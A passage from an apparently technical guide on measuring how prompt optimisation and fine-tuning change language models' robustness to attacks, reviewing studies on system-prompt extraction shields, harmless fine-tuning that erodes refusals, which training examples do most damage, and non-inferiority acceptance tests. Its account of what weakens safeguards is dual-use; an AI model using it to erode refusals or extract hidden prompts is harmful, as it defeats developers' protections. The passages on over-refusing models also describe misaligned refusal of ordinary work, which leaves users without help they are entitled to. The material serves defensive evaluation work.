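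Two datasets account for much of that gap. On TREC, which has six categories, EvoPrompt's accuracy was 1.5%, while guessing would give about 17%. Its prompt had probably caused a more basic failure, such as answers in a format that the scoring program didn't accept. Without TREC and SST-5, where it also did very badly, EvoPrompt averaged about 72% and the hand-written prompts about 86%. EvoPrompt's prompts may also have been worse at the tasks even without typos.

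By contrast, EvoPrompt's prompts did better than the hand-written ones on altered texts in the other two tasks, summarising and simplifying. The evidence therefore doesn't support the general claim in the paper's title, and results from GPT-3.5 Turbo are a poor guide to current models.

Shi and colleagues also tried to optimise for robustness. Adding all kinds of altered text to the optimiser's examples did not help, with an average of 72.3%. A more elaborate method makes damaging changes to the inputs, asks a model how the changed inputs differ from the originals, and revises the prompt accordingly. They report an average of 73.2% for this method, although the twelve figures behind it average 74.3%. Either result is only slightly better than that of the hand-written prompts on classification. The gain was larger on summaries, where the overlap with reference summaries rose from about 15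 to 21 on a 100-point scale.

Typos in a user's message are a different problem from changes to the instructions. An optimiser may find a prompt that works only in one exact wording, so a colleague who later tidies up a sentence could lose much of the gain. *Beyond Magic Words* (Wan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called TARE to avoid such prompts.

1. A language model writes several paraphrases of the current prompt, and TARE finds the one that does worst on a small batch of tasks.
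2. An optimiser receives the prompt, its worst paraphrase and feedback on what went wrong, and proposes a revision.
3. TARE paraphrases the revision too, and prefers whichever prompt has the better worst case.
4. It accepts the change only if the new worst case also holds up on separate validation tasks.

The ATARE variant changes the tone and persona freely but alters strict rules, such as the output format, only slightly, because rewording them is more likely to break the task.

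On a puzzle about tracking shuffled objects, Llama 3 8B scored 55.5% with a TextGrad prompt, 57.5% with TARE and 67.7% with ATARE. On a set of school maths problems, it scored 81.8% with all three. The puzzle had only 100 test questions, so TARE's two-point gain could easily be chance. These scores measure how well each prompt works as written, so they don't show whether it is less sensitive to rewording. Testing that would require paraphrasing the final prompts from each method and comparing how much accuracy they lose. A team can make the same comparison with only ten paraphrases each of its old and new prompts.

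### Optimising for robustness directly

An optimiser can improve resistance to attack if that is part of its goal. Jawad and Brunel (2025), in *PSM*, used one to stop attackers from extracting a system's hidden instructions. Their method leaves the system prompt alone and adds a short protective text, or shield, at the end. It looks for the shield *S* that minimises

*L*(*S*) + 100 × max(0, 0.9 − *U*(*S*)),

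where *L* measures leakage and *U* measures usefulness compared with the unprotected system. The second term is zero as long as *U* is at least 0.9. Below that, the penalty is so large that the optimiser has little to gain from a shield that makes the assistant useless.

To calculate *L*, the researchers run 50 attacks and measure how much of the system prompt each response reproduces in the right order. If *ℓᵢ* is that share for attack *i*, then

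*L* = (1/10) × ln(Σ exp(10*ℓᵢ*)).

This score is always at least as high as the worst single leak, so a shield cannot score well by stopping 49 attacks and failing completely on the last. Unlike a simple maximum, it also improves a little when one of the other attacks becomes less successful, which gives the optimiser more information. A language model proposes five shields at a time and receives the best ones so far, with their scores, before proposing the next five.

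The researchers then tested the result with attacks the optimiser had not used. The table gives the success rate, as judged by a language model, for one set of 59 attacks on 30 system prompts typical of business applications.

| Model | No defence | Fixed instruction not to reveal the prompt | Optimised shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 42% | 28% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 59% | 51% | 5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 11% | 4% |

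The shield also worked when attackers asked for the prompt in another language, a tactic that largely defeated a filter that looked for copied phrases. This is good evidence that the method generalises beyond the attacks it used. But nobody adapted the test attacks to the shields, so the results are weak evidence of how well a shield would work against an attacker who studies it.

The evidence that the shields do no harm is weaker. Jawad and Brunel measured usefulness by comparing the general meaning of each response with that of a reference answer. On one set of prompts, GPT-4.1 mini scored 115% of its unprotected level. It would be surprising for a security notice to make responses more useful, which suggests that the measure is imprecise. It could easily miss a wrong amount on an invoice. A team using this method should check its ordinary task scores and over-refusal separately.

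Optimisation can also target several goals at once. In *MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026), a coding agent rewrote the whole program around a model, including its prompts, the number of calls and the handling of answers. The agent's objective was the sum of accuracy and safety, minus a small penalty for each token.

The safety tests measure whether a system takes account of the user. For example, it should refuse to order tequila for someone who has mentioned having hepatitis, but not for an ordinary customer. Half the score comes from refusing unsafe requests and half from helping with safe ones, so a system that refuses everything scores 50%. Averaged over 12 models, MoMHa scored 78.1%, prompts from TextGrad 74.7%, prompts from GEPA 66.9%, and an unoptimised step-by-step reasoning prompt 64.2%.

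The same comparison lists 56.9% for a program from a search for accuracy alone, but the researchers ran the safety tests on a standard starting program instead of one the search had produced. The figure is therefore not evidence that such a search harms safety. None of the tests involved a jailbreak.

Safety improved, and average accuracy across all 17 tasks was 11 points higher than with the comparison program. But accuracy fell by about 12 points on two of the tasks, multiple-choice questions and finding names in text. The higher average would be of little use to a team whose product depends on one of those two tasks.

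### When optimisation helps, harms or only appears to

Optimisation improved robustness most clearly when the score rewarded the right behaviour, as with prompt extraction and the tests that took account of the user. The helpfulness score of Zhao and colleagues seems to have done this by accident. The clearest harm came from optimising on harmful requests with a score that gave too little weight to safety.

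Most teams are in neither position, because they optimise on ordinary tasks and use a score that doesn't measure resistance to attacks. The experiments give them little basis for predicting how their ASR will change. Zhao and colleagues optimised on harmful requests, Han and Kim tested no attacks, and imranahamed had five tasks and a baseline agent that didn't work. Their ASR could rise or fall, since even rewording a system prompt without optimisation can change ASR.

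When the ASR does change, a few checks help to show whether the change is real:

- If it fell, compare the rates among only those responses that ended normally. If they are equal, the fall probably came from the output limit.
- If it rose from a low level, check whether the old system could do the tasks at all.
- If the figure is the worst or best of many candidates, test that candidate again on fresh prompts.
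- If the optimiser has run only once, run it at least twice more before blaming or crediting the method.

A team that finds a real loss of robustness can often repair it without losing the gain in task score. It can delete the lines that caused the loss, add protective text, or include refusals in the score and repeat the prompt search. Each repair produces a new prompt, which needs its own comparison with the original baseline.

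## What fine-tuning does to measured robustness

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the training data is harmless. Qi and colleagues reported this in 2023 in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* Later estimates of how much damage harmless data does vary widely, probably largely because the studies trained their models differently.

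### From 0% to 67% after 100 harmless examples

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, first trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one of two responses. Its attack success rate (ASR) was then 0% on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests with no jailbreak added. Fine-tuning it on 100 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, raised the ASR to 66.96%. Using 5,000 examples instead raised it to 67.88%. Both figures are consistent with a test of 330 requests, in which case using 5,000 examples rather than 100 led to only three more successful attacks.

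The results were much the same for models as their developers had released them. The table compares two ways of training on Alpaca. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, while LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. MMLU is a general-knowledge test on which guessing scores 25%.

| Model and method | ASR: before | 100 examples | 5,000 examples | MMLU: before | 100 examples | 5,000 examples |
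|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, full | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, full | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3% | 74.2% | 71.7% |

Full fine-tuning on 100 examples lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by almost 14 points, and 5,000 examples lowered it nearly to the level of guessing. Few teams would ship either version. Qwen is more worrying because 100 examples lowered its MMLU score by under 5 points but raised its attack success rate (ASR) by 56 points. With LoRA, 100 examples did no measurable harm to either model, but 5,000 raised Llama's ASR to 44.8% while lowering its MMLU score by only about 3 points. A team that checked only general ability might well have accepted that model.

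The size of the loss also depends on the starting point and the test. Guo and colleagues gave one Llama model extra safety training on about 10,000 examples, then fine-tuned it on 100 harmless ones. On HEx-PHI, its ASR rose from 0% to 59.6%, far above the 6.2% for Meta's released model. On StrongREJECT's requests, the ASR rose from about 10% to 53%, close to the released model's 55%, so by that test the harmless examples had only undone the extra safety training.

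### A proposed mechanism

Guo and colleagues propose that the fine-tuned model still detects harmful requests, but that its last layers no longer turn this detection into a refusal. They call turning detection into refusal "routing", and they tested the idea in several ways.

They began by measuring how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the weights. For each of *N* = 100 harmful requests, they calculated the gradient *gᵢ* of the log-probability of a refusal. For each block of weights, they then formed an empirical Fisher matrix,

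*F* = (1/*N*) Σ *gᵢgᵢ*ᵀ.

The largest eigenvalue of *F*, called sharpness, measures sensitivity in the most sensitive direction. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples lowered the sharpness of the middle layers but multiplied it by 11.2 in part of the last layer. For answers to science questions, the same part became only 1.2 times as sharp.

This rise in sharpness may be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause. When a model is almost certain to refuse, the gradient of the refusal's log-probability is close to zero, and it tends to grow as refusal becomes less likely. So anything that stopped the model from refusing would tend to raise the sharpness somewhere, which makes sharpness better evidence of where the change happened than of why it happened.

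The researchers next decoded the internal state after each layer as if it were the model's output. In the fine-tuned model, the signal for refusal words still grew through the middle and late layers, but the signal for compliant words rose earlier and ended higher. This fits the idea that the model still detects the harm.

They also copied internal states from the safe model into the fine-tuned one while both processed the same request. Copying the final layer's state restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing. However, a model calculates its next word almost directly from that state, so copying it would restore nearly all of the preference even if the damage had begun much earlier. The results for other layers are more informative. Copying had more effect at later layers, which suggests that much of the change happens late.

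If the model still recognises harm, it should be easy to repair. Training on ten examples of refusals brought the ASR back to 0% in a model fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples, and 50 refusals were enough for a model fine-tuned on 5,000. Forcing each response to begin with an apology cut the ASR from 59.6% to 2.1% in one model and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another, without further training. But an apology makes a refusal the natural way to continue, whether or not the model has recognised harm. Guo and colleagues found that the repaired models kept most of their general ability, but did not check whether they had started to refuse harmless requests.

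A rival explanation is that most of the damage comes from a minority of examples whose updates conflict with earlier safety training. To test it, the researchers selected the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. The released Llama model's ASR was 52.7% with one selection method and 66.7% with another, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. Avoiding conflict reduced the damage to this model but did not come close to preventing it.

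### What the features of a dataset can explain

Pandey and colleagues' domain data did far less damage. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on six datasets, then tested each model with three attacks and with plain harmful requests.

| Training data | Average ASR under attack | ASR on plain requests |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 18.8% | 17.0% |
| Ordinary instructions (Alpaca) | 20.4% | 17.5% |
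| Electrical engineering | 20.0% | 17.0% |
| Law | 21.7% | 17.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 21.7% | 17.8% |
| Harmful examples, first set | 42.5% | 57.0% |
| Harmful examples, second set | 61.7% | 62.3% |

The paper describes the legal and cybersecurity models as more vulnerable. The attack success rates are consistent with a test of 80 requests, so the largest rise for any single attack on those models, 5 percentage points, amounts to four requests. Even if no earlier success had disappeared, the exact paired test would give a *p*-value of 0.125. The harmful data clearly had an effect, but these results can't show whether the domain data did.

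Pandey and colleagues found six dataset features that correlated with a higher ASR: longer responses, more toxic language in prompts, more toxic language in responses, a more negative tone in prompts, more varied vocabulary in prompts and less varied vocabulary in responses. The correlations were between 0.61 and 0.71 in absolute value, all with *p*-values below 0.01. Those *p*-values match a sample of 18, which counts each of the six datasets once per attack. With only six independent observations, even a correlation of 0.71 has a *p*-value above 0.1.

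The features are also hard to separate. The two harmful datasets have longer and more toxic responses than the ordinary, engineering and legal ones, and longer texts repeat more of their words. Since those two datasets also produced by far the highest ASRs, any feature that distinguishes them will correlate with ASR, whether or not it affects ASR.

The paper also uses mediation analysis to argue for a causal link. This method splits a feature's estimated effect into a direct part and a part that acts through an intermediate change, here drift in the model's internal representations. For toxic prompts, 0.82 of an estimated total effect of 0.88 acted through drift. For toxic responses, the estimated direct effect was 0.84, but its *p*-value was 0.59, so the true effect could easily be zero. The analysis assumes that no other difference between the datasets affects both the feature and the outcome,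 yet these datasets differ in subject, size, style and source. The results are useful for choosing what to test next, but they do not support a causal claim, which would need an experiment that changes only one feature of a dataset.

### Which harmless examples do damage

In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested their suspicion that training on a harmless example weakens a model's safety if the original model would have refused the request, because the model learns to answer where it used to refuse. They reworded each of 100 ordinary requests in four ways, which the model refused increasingly often, and kept the harmless answers the same. After training Llama 3.1 8B on each version with LoRA, they had another model rate its responses to 520 harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help).

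| Training requests | Refused before training | Average harm score after training |
|---|---|---|
| First rewording | 6% | 1.07 |
| Second rewording | 18% | 1.62 |
| Third rewording | 49% | 1.72 |
| Fourth rewording | 88% | 2.03 |

The original wording gave a score of 1.00, and the untrained model scored 1.01. Because the topics, answers and amount of training were the same, the rise most likely comes from the wording of the requests. Each version was trained only once, so the gap between 1.62 and 1.72 means little. The overall pattern is still much better evidence than correlations across six unrelated datasets.

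A high refusal rate before training did not by itself lead to a high ASR afterwards. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues took harmless requests and added words that tend to trigger refusals. When the words always came at the end, the model refused 94% of the requests before training, but its ASR on harmful requests afterwards was only 5%. When they were scattered through the text, the model refused 91% before training and the ASR afterwards was 69%. The model had apparently learned to ignore the words when they always came at the end, and to refuse less in general when they were scattered.

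These ASRs come from a keyword rule, so they overstate the danger. In the main experiment, which used 1,000 reworded examples, the same model had an ASR of 94% but an average harm score of 2.82. The average harm score was 4.64 after training on explicitly harmful data and 1.13 after training on 1,000 ordinary Alpaca examples.

A team can use this result before training by running the original model on the requests in its training set and counting the refusals. If the team is fine-tuning because the model refuses legitimate questions about forged invoices, its dataset may consist largely of the riskiest kind of harmless example. A content filter is unlikely to help, since one filter flagged none of the reworded examples.

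A few such examples in a large dataset probably matter less. In a smaller Llama model trained on 1,000 examples in total, the ASR was between 11% and 15% when the reworded examples made up a tenth to a half of the data, and 72% when they made up nine-tenths. But diluting them does not reliably keep the ASR low. Adding 2,000 maths problems to 1,000 reworded examples still gave an ASR of 56%, and adding 2,000 dialogue summaries instead gave 96%. The number of risky examples and the kind of data mixed with them seem to matter as well as their share.

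### Learning rate, optimiser and method

These three studies all trained Llama 3.1 8B on Alpaca data but got very different results. Full fine-tuning on 100 examples raised the ASR by 69 points, while Pandey and colleagues' LoRA runs raised it by half a point on plain requests, and Wang and colleagues' LoRA runs barely changed the harm score. The studies also used different harmful requests and judges, but those differences are probably too small to explain the gap. Perhaps any harmless data can weaken safeguards when training is aggressive, but only particular kinds of example do so when it is gentler.

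Guo and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Kim and colleagues, *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, which attributes much of the loss of safety to aggressive training settings. Guo and colleagues' own comparison cannot show which setting is responsible. Full fine-tuning used a learning rate (the size of each update) of 0.00005 and batches of 20, while LoRA used 0.0002 and batches of 32. LoRA's learning rate was four times as high but applied to far fewer weights, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

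The same problem affects their test of ASAM, an optimiser designed to find weights where small changes affect the loss less. After full fine-tuning on 100 examples, Qwen's ASR was 32.7% with ASAM and 63.6% with ordinary training, and Llama's was 63.3% and 75.4%. With 5,000 examples, the two methods gave similar ASRs. But ASAM used batches of 10, so it made twice as many updates as ordinary training did on the same data. A team has to change one setting at a time to find out what protects a model.

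Teams usually choose a learning rate by trying several and keeping the one with the best task score. Like automatic prompt search, this method doesn't take safeguards into account. Measuring the ASR of the model trained at each rate on the development prompts takes little extra work, and it may reveal a rate that gives nearly the same task score with less damage to the safeguards.

### Random seeds and checkpoints

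Guo and colleagues averaged two random seeds without publishing the spread between them, and Wang and colleagues used only one seed in their main experiments. Guo and colleagues do give two sets of figures for what appears to be the same condition, training on 100 random Alpaca examples, and these give a rough indication of how much results vary. The figures differ by 0.8, 2.7 and 3.8 points for the three versions of Llama. Variation of that size is trivial compared with a rise of 60 points, but it is larger than the effect of legal data in the study by Pandey and colleagues.

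Measured robustness also depends on when training stops. Pandey and colleagues tested a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. They used an attack that directly manipulates the model's numerical representation of the prompt. It succeeded 62.5% of the time before training.

| Training data | Step 300 | Step 350 | Step 400 | Step 450 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
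| Law | 71.3% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 66.3% | 57.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 65.0% | 57.5% | 61.3% | 65.0% | 70.0% |

One checkpoint is a poor basis for a claim about how training on legal data affects robustness. A team would report a loss if it stopped at step 300 and a gain if it stopped at step 500. Some of this difference is sampling noise, since a change of 8.75 points is seven requests out of 80.

Safety can also change abruptly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, trained Qwen3 8B on 5,000 harmless examples and tracked how far its weights moved in the direction that harmful training would have pushed them. The safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 while the weights were moving quickly early in training, then dropped below 1 after the movement slowed. The researchers suggest that safety withstands a certain amount of drift and then fails suddenly.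 A team that tests an early checkpoint can't assume that the result still holds after another day of training.

In *TAMPERTEST*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) also found that safety and ability did not decline steadily but temporarily recovered at times. They fine-tuned 11 models on hostile data and tested them every 100 steps, with 100 questions per benchmark. With so few questions, some of the recoveries may be noise.

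The team should therefore choose its checkpoint by task score on development data, run the full comparison on that checkpoint, and test a few neighbouring checkpoints on a smaller set. If the neighbours have similar ASRs, the result probably does not depend on the exact stopping point.

### The system prompt in training and in testing

If a chat model's training examples include a system prompt, that prompt may differ from the one used in testing or in the product. None of the experiments above isolated the effect of this mismatch, but there are reasons to expect an effect. In the experiment with added words, the model learned to treat words in a fixed place as a special case. A system prompt is much longer and comes at the start of every example, so a model might tie some of what it learns to that prompt.

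If so, a test without the training prompt could miss a loss that users would encounter. This might explain why one dataset did so little damage in the tests by Wang, Hu and colleagues. Its examples are harmless but come with a role-play system prompt that presents the model as absolutely obedient. After training on this dataset, harm scores were between 1.00 and 1.26 on the same 520 harmful requests, close to those for ordinary data. The researchers tested all their models with the same fixed set-up, so those scores may describe only the model's behaviour without the role-play prompt.

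A mismatch between the test prompt and the product's prompt could also exaggerate a loss of robustness. Suppose a team trains a model on its invoice examples with no system prompt, but the product's system prompt includes a sentence about what to refuse. A test without the product's prompt may measure a high attack success rate that the sentence would have reduced.

The team should save the full text of a few training examples and a few test prompts, including the markers that separate the speakers, and compare them line by line. It should then test the fine-tuned model with the production prompt, and with the training prompt as well if it is different.

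### Training for stable task performance

Developers can also fine-tune a model to make it less sensitive to wording. Sadrieh and Štefánik (*Prompt-Robust Language Models*, 2026) compared several ways of doing this on four models that had not yet learned to follow instructions. They trained on 48 datasets and tested on 11 others with different types of task. Each dataset came with several templates, which present the same question in different words or layouts. The table gives the score with the worst template, where 1 means every response matched the reference answer.

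| Training method | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template per dataset | 0.308 | 0.416 | 0.210 | 0.519 |
| Many templates, one per batch | 0.449 | 0.462 | 0.363 | 0.493 |
| Many templates, shuffled | 0.406 | 0.485 | 0.310 | 0.458 |
| All templates of an example in one batch | 0.452 | 0.467 | 0.379 | 0.464 |
| PPCL | 0.368 | 0.480 | 0.316 | 0.470 |
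| CoIN | 0.392 | 0.480 | 0.302 | 0.530 |

Training on many templates, but with only one in each batch, raised the worst score of Llama 3.2 1B from 0.210 to 0.363. Multi-template training involves more updates, so the researchers also trained the single-template model for five times as long. Its worst score reached only 0.242, so the variety of templates accounts for most of the gain. But most of the multi-template methods lowered the worst score of Llama 3.1 8B, which did best to begin with.

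Much of the sensitivity remained. The gap between the best and worst templates was still 40% to 57% of performance, depending on the method. In the published scores, the gap averaged over the four models was about 56% of the average score for single-template training and 42% for one-template batches. None of these tests involved an attack, so they don't show how such training affects safeguards.

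Sadrieh and Štefánik recommend one-template batches or simple shuffling over putting all versions of an example in one batch, because different templates often move the same weight in opposite directions. This happened between at least two templates for 57% to 64% of the weights, though five templates with random update directions would conflict on about 94%. The scores only partly fit the explanation, since putting all versions together gave both small models their highest worst-template scores but lowered their best-template scores.

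#### Why the consistency penalties did not generalise

PPCL and CoIN each add a penalty to the training objective. PPCL penalises differences in the model's output probabilities between two wordings of the same question. CoIN's penalty is meant to give different wordings of a question similar internal representations, and to keep different questions apart. Both methods rarely did better than varying the templates.

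To find out why, Sadrieh and Štefánik measured the quantity that each penalty was meant to change. CoIN's penalty applies after the model has read the correct answer, and there it worked. On a measure of how well the representations group wordings of the same question, CoIN scored 0.74 to 0.79, while no other method exceeded 0.063. In use, however, the model must start responding before seeing any answer. At that point, CoIN's advantage shrank to 0.03 or less on the Qwen models, and some of the simpler methods did better on the Llama models.

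PPCL's penalty targets inconsistency across wordings, but its benefit did not carry over to new tasks. On unseen examples of the training tasks, PPCL made the two Llama models more consistent than any other method did. On new types of task, Llama 3.2 1B was less consistent with PPCL than with any other multi-template method. Training on varied templates had already cut inconsistency on familiar tasks to between a half and a fifth of its original level, so the penalty could reduce it only a little further.

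The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each model and penalty, but did not tune the penalty's strength for every model. They took CoIN's strength from its original paper and tuned PPCL's only on the two small models, so better settings might narrow the gap. A team that trains with any such penalty should test it on task types absent from the training data, because PPCL would have looked successful if tested only on familiar ones.

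### When accuracy under attack hides a loss

Accuracy under attack can improve even as attacks succeed more often. Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) found this in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*. They trained ten older or smaller models to detect biased text, either directly on 600 examples of the target type or first on 12,000 examples of a related type. They then replaced words with near-synonyms in texts the models had classified correctly, to try to make the models misclassify them.

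For GPT-2 Medium on gender bias, the extra stage raised accuracy from 74.3% to 80.6% and the attack success rate from 45.2% to 49.1%. Accuracy under attack barely changed, from 40.8% to 41.0%.

The extra training stage raised the attack success rate (ASR) in 25 of the 30 combinations of model and target dataset, and in 18 of those 25 it also raised accuracy. The models were classifiers under synonym attacks, not chat assistants facing jailbreaks. Because both versions of each model learned the target task, the study can separate the effect of the extra stage from the effect of learning the task, which a simple before-and-after test cannot do.

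### Comparisons that isolate a cause

A team that fine-tunes a model and also rewrites its system prompt needs a similar comparison. It should test three sets of weights, each with both the old and the new prompt: the original model, the model tuned on the team's data, and a control model tuned on other harmless data. The ASRs below are invented.

| Weights | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
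| Original | 8% | 10% |
| Control, tuned on other data | 14% | 16% |
| Tuned on the team's data | 15% | 24% |

A simple before-and-after test would compare the 8% with the 24% and find a rise of 16 points. The full table divides it up.

- The new prompt adds 2 points on the original weights (10 − 8).
- Training on unrelated data adds 6 points with the old prompt (14 − 8), so the training settings are probably responsible.
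- The team's own data add only 1 more point with the old prompt (15 − 14).
- The remaining 7 points appear only when the team's data and the new prompt come together. The new prompt adds 9 points to the tuned model but 2 to the control.

Each cause needs a different remedy. Removing suspicious examples would do little about the 6 points, but a lower learning rate or LoRA might help. For the 7 points, the team should look at how its training examples used the new prompt. If none of them paired it with a refusal, the model may have learned to always answer when that prompt is present.

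The control is informative only if it resembles the tuned model in everything except the content of its training data. It should be trained on the same number of examples, of similar length, with the same system prompt, learning rate, number of updates and rule for choosing a checkpoint. Its training data should contain only requests that the original model does not refuse. If the team suspects that one feature of its own data affects robustness, a closer control keeps the answers and changes only that feature, as Wang, Hu and colleagues did with their rewordings.

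A control can also fail in a way that doesn't show up in the ASR. Wang, Hu and colleagues trained two more models on the same reworded requests, paired with refusals instead of answers. The ASR was 0% for both, as their theory predicted. But one model refused every ordinary instruction and the other refused 66.5% of them, so the researchers concluded that the result was no evidence for the theory. Each control therefore has to be tested on the harmless look-alikes and ordinary tasks as well as the attacks.

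The combined effect of 7 points comes from four measured rates instead of two. If the two paired differences are independent and vary about equally, its standard error is about 1.4 times that of a single paired difference, and the team needs about twice as many prompts to detect an effect of the same size. The team also needs to repeat the training for both trained rows with several random seeds to support a claim about the data.

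To save money, a team can first test the original and tuned models with both prompts, which requires no extra training. If the tuned model's ASR is no higher than the original's with either prompt, and the test was large enough to detect a meaningful loss of robustness, the team can skip the control. It still has to search for new attacks on the tuned weights.

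## Deciding whether to accept the change

A team that knows what caused a rise in the attack success rate (ASR) still has to decide whether to ship the change. Many teams accept a change unless a test finds a significant loss of robustness. Under that rule, a harmful change is more likely to pass when the test is small.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose a team considers a 2-point rise in ASR harmful, and 4.25% of verdicts differ between the old and new systems, as in the earlier 400-prompt example. The team could accept a change whenever the usual two-sided test finds no significant rise, or only when the one-sided 95% upper bound on the rise is below 2 points. The table gives the approximate chance of acceptance under each rule.

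| Independent prompts | True rise of 2 points, "no significant rise" rule | True rise of 2 points, upper-bound rule | No true change, upper-bound rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 72% | 5% | 39% |
| 400 | 50% | 5% | 62% |
| 1,600 | 3% | 5% | 99% |

When the test is small, the "no significant rise" rule lets harmful changes reach users, whereas the upper-bound rule makes the team turn down good changes. The upper-bound rule therefore gives the team a reason to run a larger test.

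*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) simulated an update that improved 31 categories and worsened one by slightly more than the permitted loss. With 512 examples per category, a rule requiring no detected harm accepted the update in 99.7% of trials, partly because correcting for 32 comparisons made harm harder to detect. A rule requiring evidence that every loss was tolerable accepted it in 2.6%. The loss was only just over the limit, so 99.7% is close to the worst case for the no-detected-harm rule. But in a separate calculation, where the true loss was four times the permitted one and the measurement was imprecise, that rule still accepted the change 56% of the time.

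### The non-inferiority margin

Drug regulators have long used the upper-bound rule, which they call a non-inferiority test. The non-inferiority margin, *M*, is the largest loss of robustness that the team will accept, fixed before it sees the result. The test starts by assuming that the new system's ASR is at least *M* higher than the old one's. The team accepts the change only if

measured rise + 1.645 × standard error < *M*.

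The left-hand side is the one-sided 95% upper bound. *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, illustrates how a new drug can do exactly as well as the old one in a trial and still fail, because the trial was too small to rule out a large loss. A new drug can also be demonstrably worse and still pass, because the loss is smaller than the margin. *Safety Under Scaffolding* gives an example of the second result in AI, where one scaffold had a statistically significant effect on safety scores, but the effect was within the study's 2-point margin.

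### Choosing the margin

A margin should follow from the harm a team can tolerate. One way to calculate it is

*M* = extra successful attacks tolerated / attacked requests expected in the same period.

If an invoice assistant receives 1,000 attacked requests a month, and the company can tolerate 20 more rude or off-topic replies a month, the margin is 2 percentage points. If the company can tolerate only one more leak of a customer's invoice per year, the margin is 1/12,000, or about 0.008 percentage points. Showing that the attack success rate is that low would take about 36,000 independent prompts with no successful attacks. The company would do better to deny the assistant access to other customers' invoices.

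The margin should be stricter when attackers can retry a request. Suppose every request is equally likely to succeed, and the one-shot ASR rises from 1% to 3%. For an attacker who tries each request 50 times, the ASR rises from 39% to 78%. If one success per request is enough to cause the harm, the margin should apply to the any-of-*K* ASR.

The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) warns against choosing a margin merely because a trial of affordable size can meet it. It also says a company may not widen the margin because it expects the new drug to have other advantages. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) allows a team that can't afford enough test questions to widen its margin if it reports the margin it used. That may be reasonable for general accuracy, but the amount of harm users can tolerate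 does not depend on the testing budget.

Margins are still rare in AI. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model (one shrunk to run more cheaply) was as good as the original, and none relied on a numerical margin set in advance. Among safety studies, *Safety Under Scaffolding* used a margin of 2 points, as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a deployment decision. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026), which tested whether a method of speeding up models affects safety, used 3 points. Neither margin suits every product, because a 2-point rise doubles an ASR of 2% but hardly changes one of 40%.

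### The 400-prompt example

In the earlier example, the ASR rose by 1.75 points, with a standard error of about 1.03. The upper bound is

1.75 + 1.645 × 1.03 = 3.4 points.

With a 2-point margin, the team should not accept the change, even though the ordinary paired test found no significant harm (*p* = 0.14). Both drug regulators use a stricter bound. It is equivalent to replacing 1.645 with 1.96, and here it would be 3.8 points.

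The number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of passing is about

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (*d* − δ²) / (*M* − δ)²,

where *d* is the share of verdicts that differ and δ is the true rise. If δ is zero, this reduces to Singh's formula, and the team needs 6.18 × 0.0425 / 0.02², or about 660 prompts. Singh intends the formula for showing that a difference is small in both directions, where it gives a chance of only about 60%, but it is right for the one-sided question here.

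The number of prompts needed depends heavily on δ. About 290 are enough if the change truly lowers the ASR by 1 point, but the team needs about 2,600 if it truly raises the ASR by 1 point and about 42,000 if it truly raises it by 1.75 points. For a team whose first test found a rise of 1.75 points, 660 prompts may therefore be too few. These figures assume that each prompt comes from a separate seed.

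### Checking that the test could fail

Careless testing makes two systems look more alike than they are, which makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass. Both drug regulators therefore ask for evidence that a trial could have detected a difference. If a judge has the same error rates on both systems, the measured rise is the true rise multiplied by (TPR − FPR). With a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.05, a true rise of 3 points is measured as 1.95, just inside a 2-point margin. The team should correct the rise and its standard error before applying the rule. Attacks too weak to succeed against either system also hide differences.

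A team can test its acceptance rule directly by weakening the system on purpose. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) describes an automated release gate for an assistant that handles support tickets. Removing key safety rules from the assistant's prompt cut the share of responses that complied with policy by 97 points on one dataset and 93 on another, and the gate rejected the change. Drops that large are easy to catch, so a team should try a moderate weakening, such as deleting one sentence about refusals. The gate in the paper also rejected a variant whose compliance fell by only 2 points on one dataset, or about one ticket in 60, so it may reject harmless changes too.

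### Combining several measures

The team needs a condition for each kind of result it cares about. The margins below are examples for the invoice assistant.

| Measure | Condition for accepting the change | Example limit |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | The lower bound on the gain is above the limit. | 0 points |
| ASR, minor harm (rude or off-topic replies) | The upper bound on the rise is below the margin. | 2 points |
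| ASR, serious harm (help with forging an invoice) | The upper bound on the rise is below the margin. | 1 point |
| ASR, critical harm (leaking a customer's data) | There is no confirmed new success, and the upper bound on the ASR itself is below a ceiling. | 0.5% |
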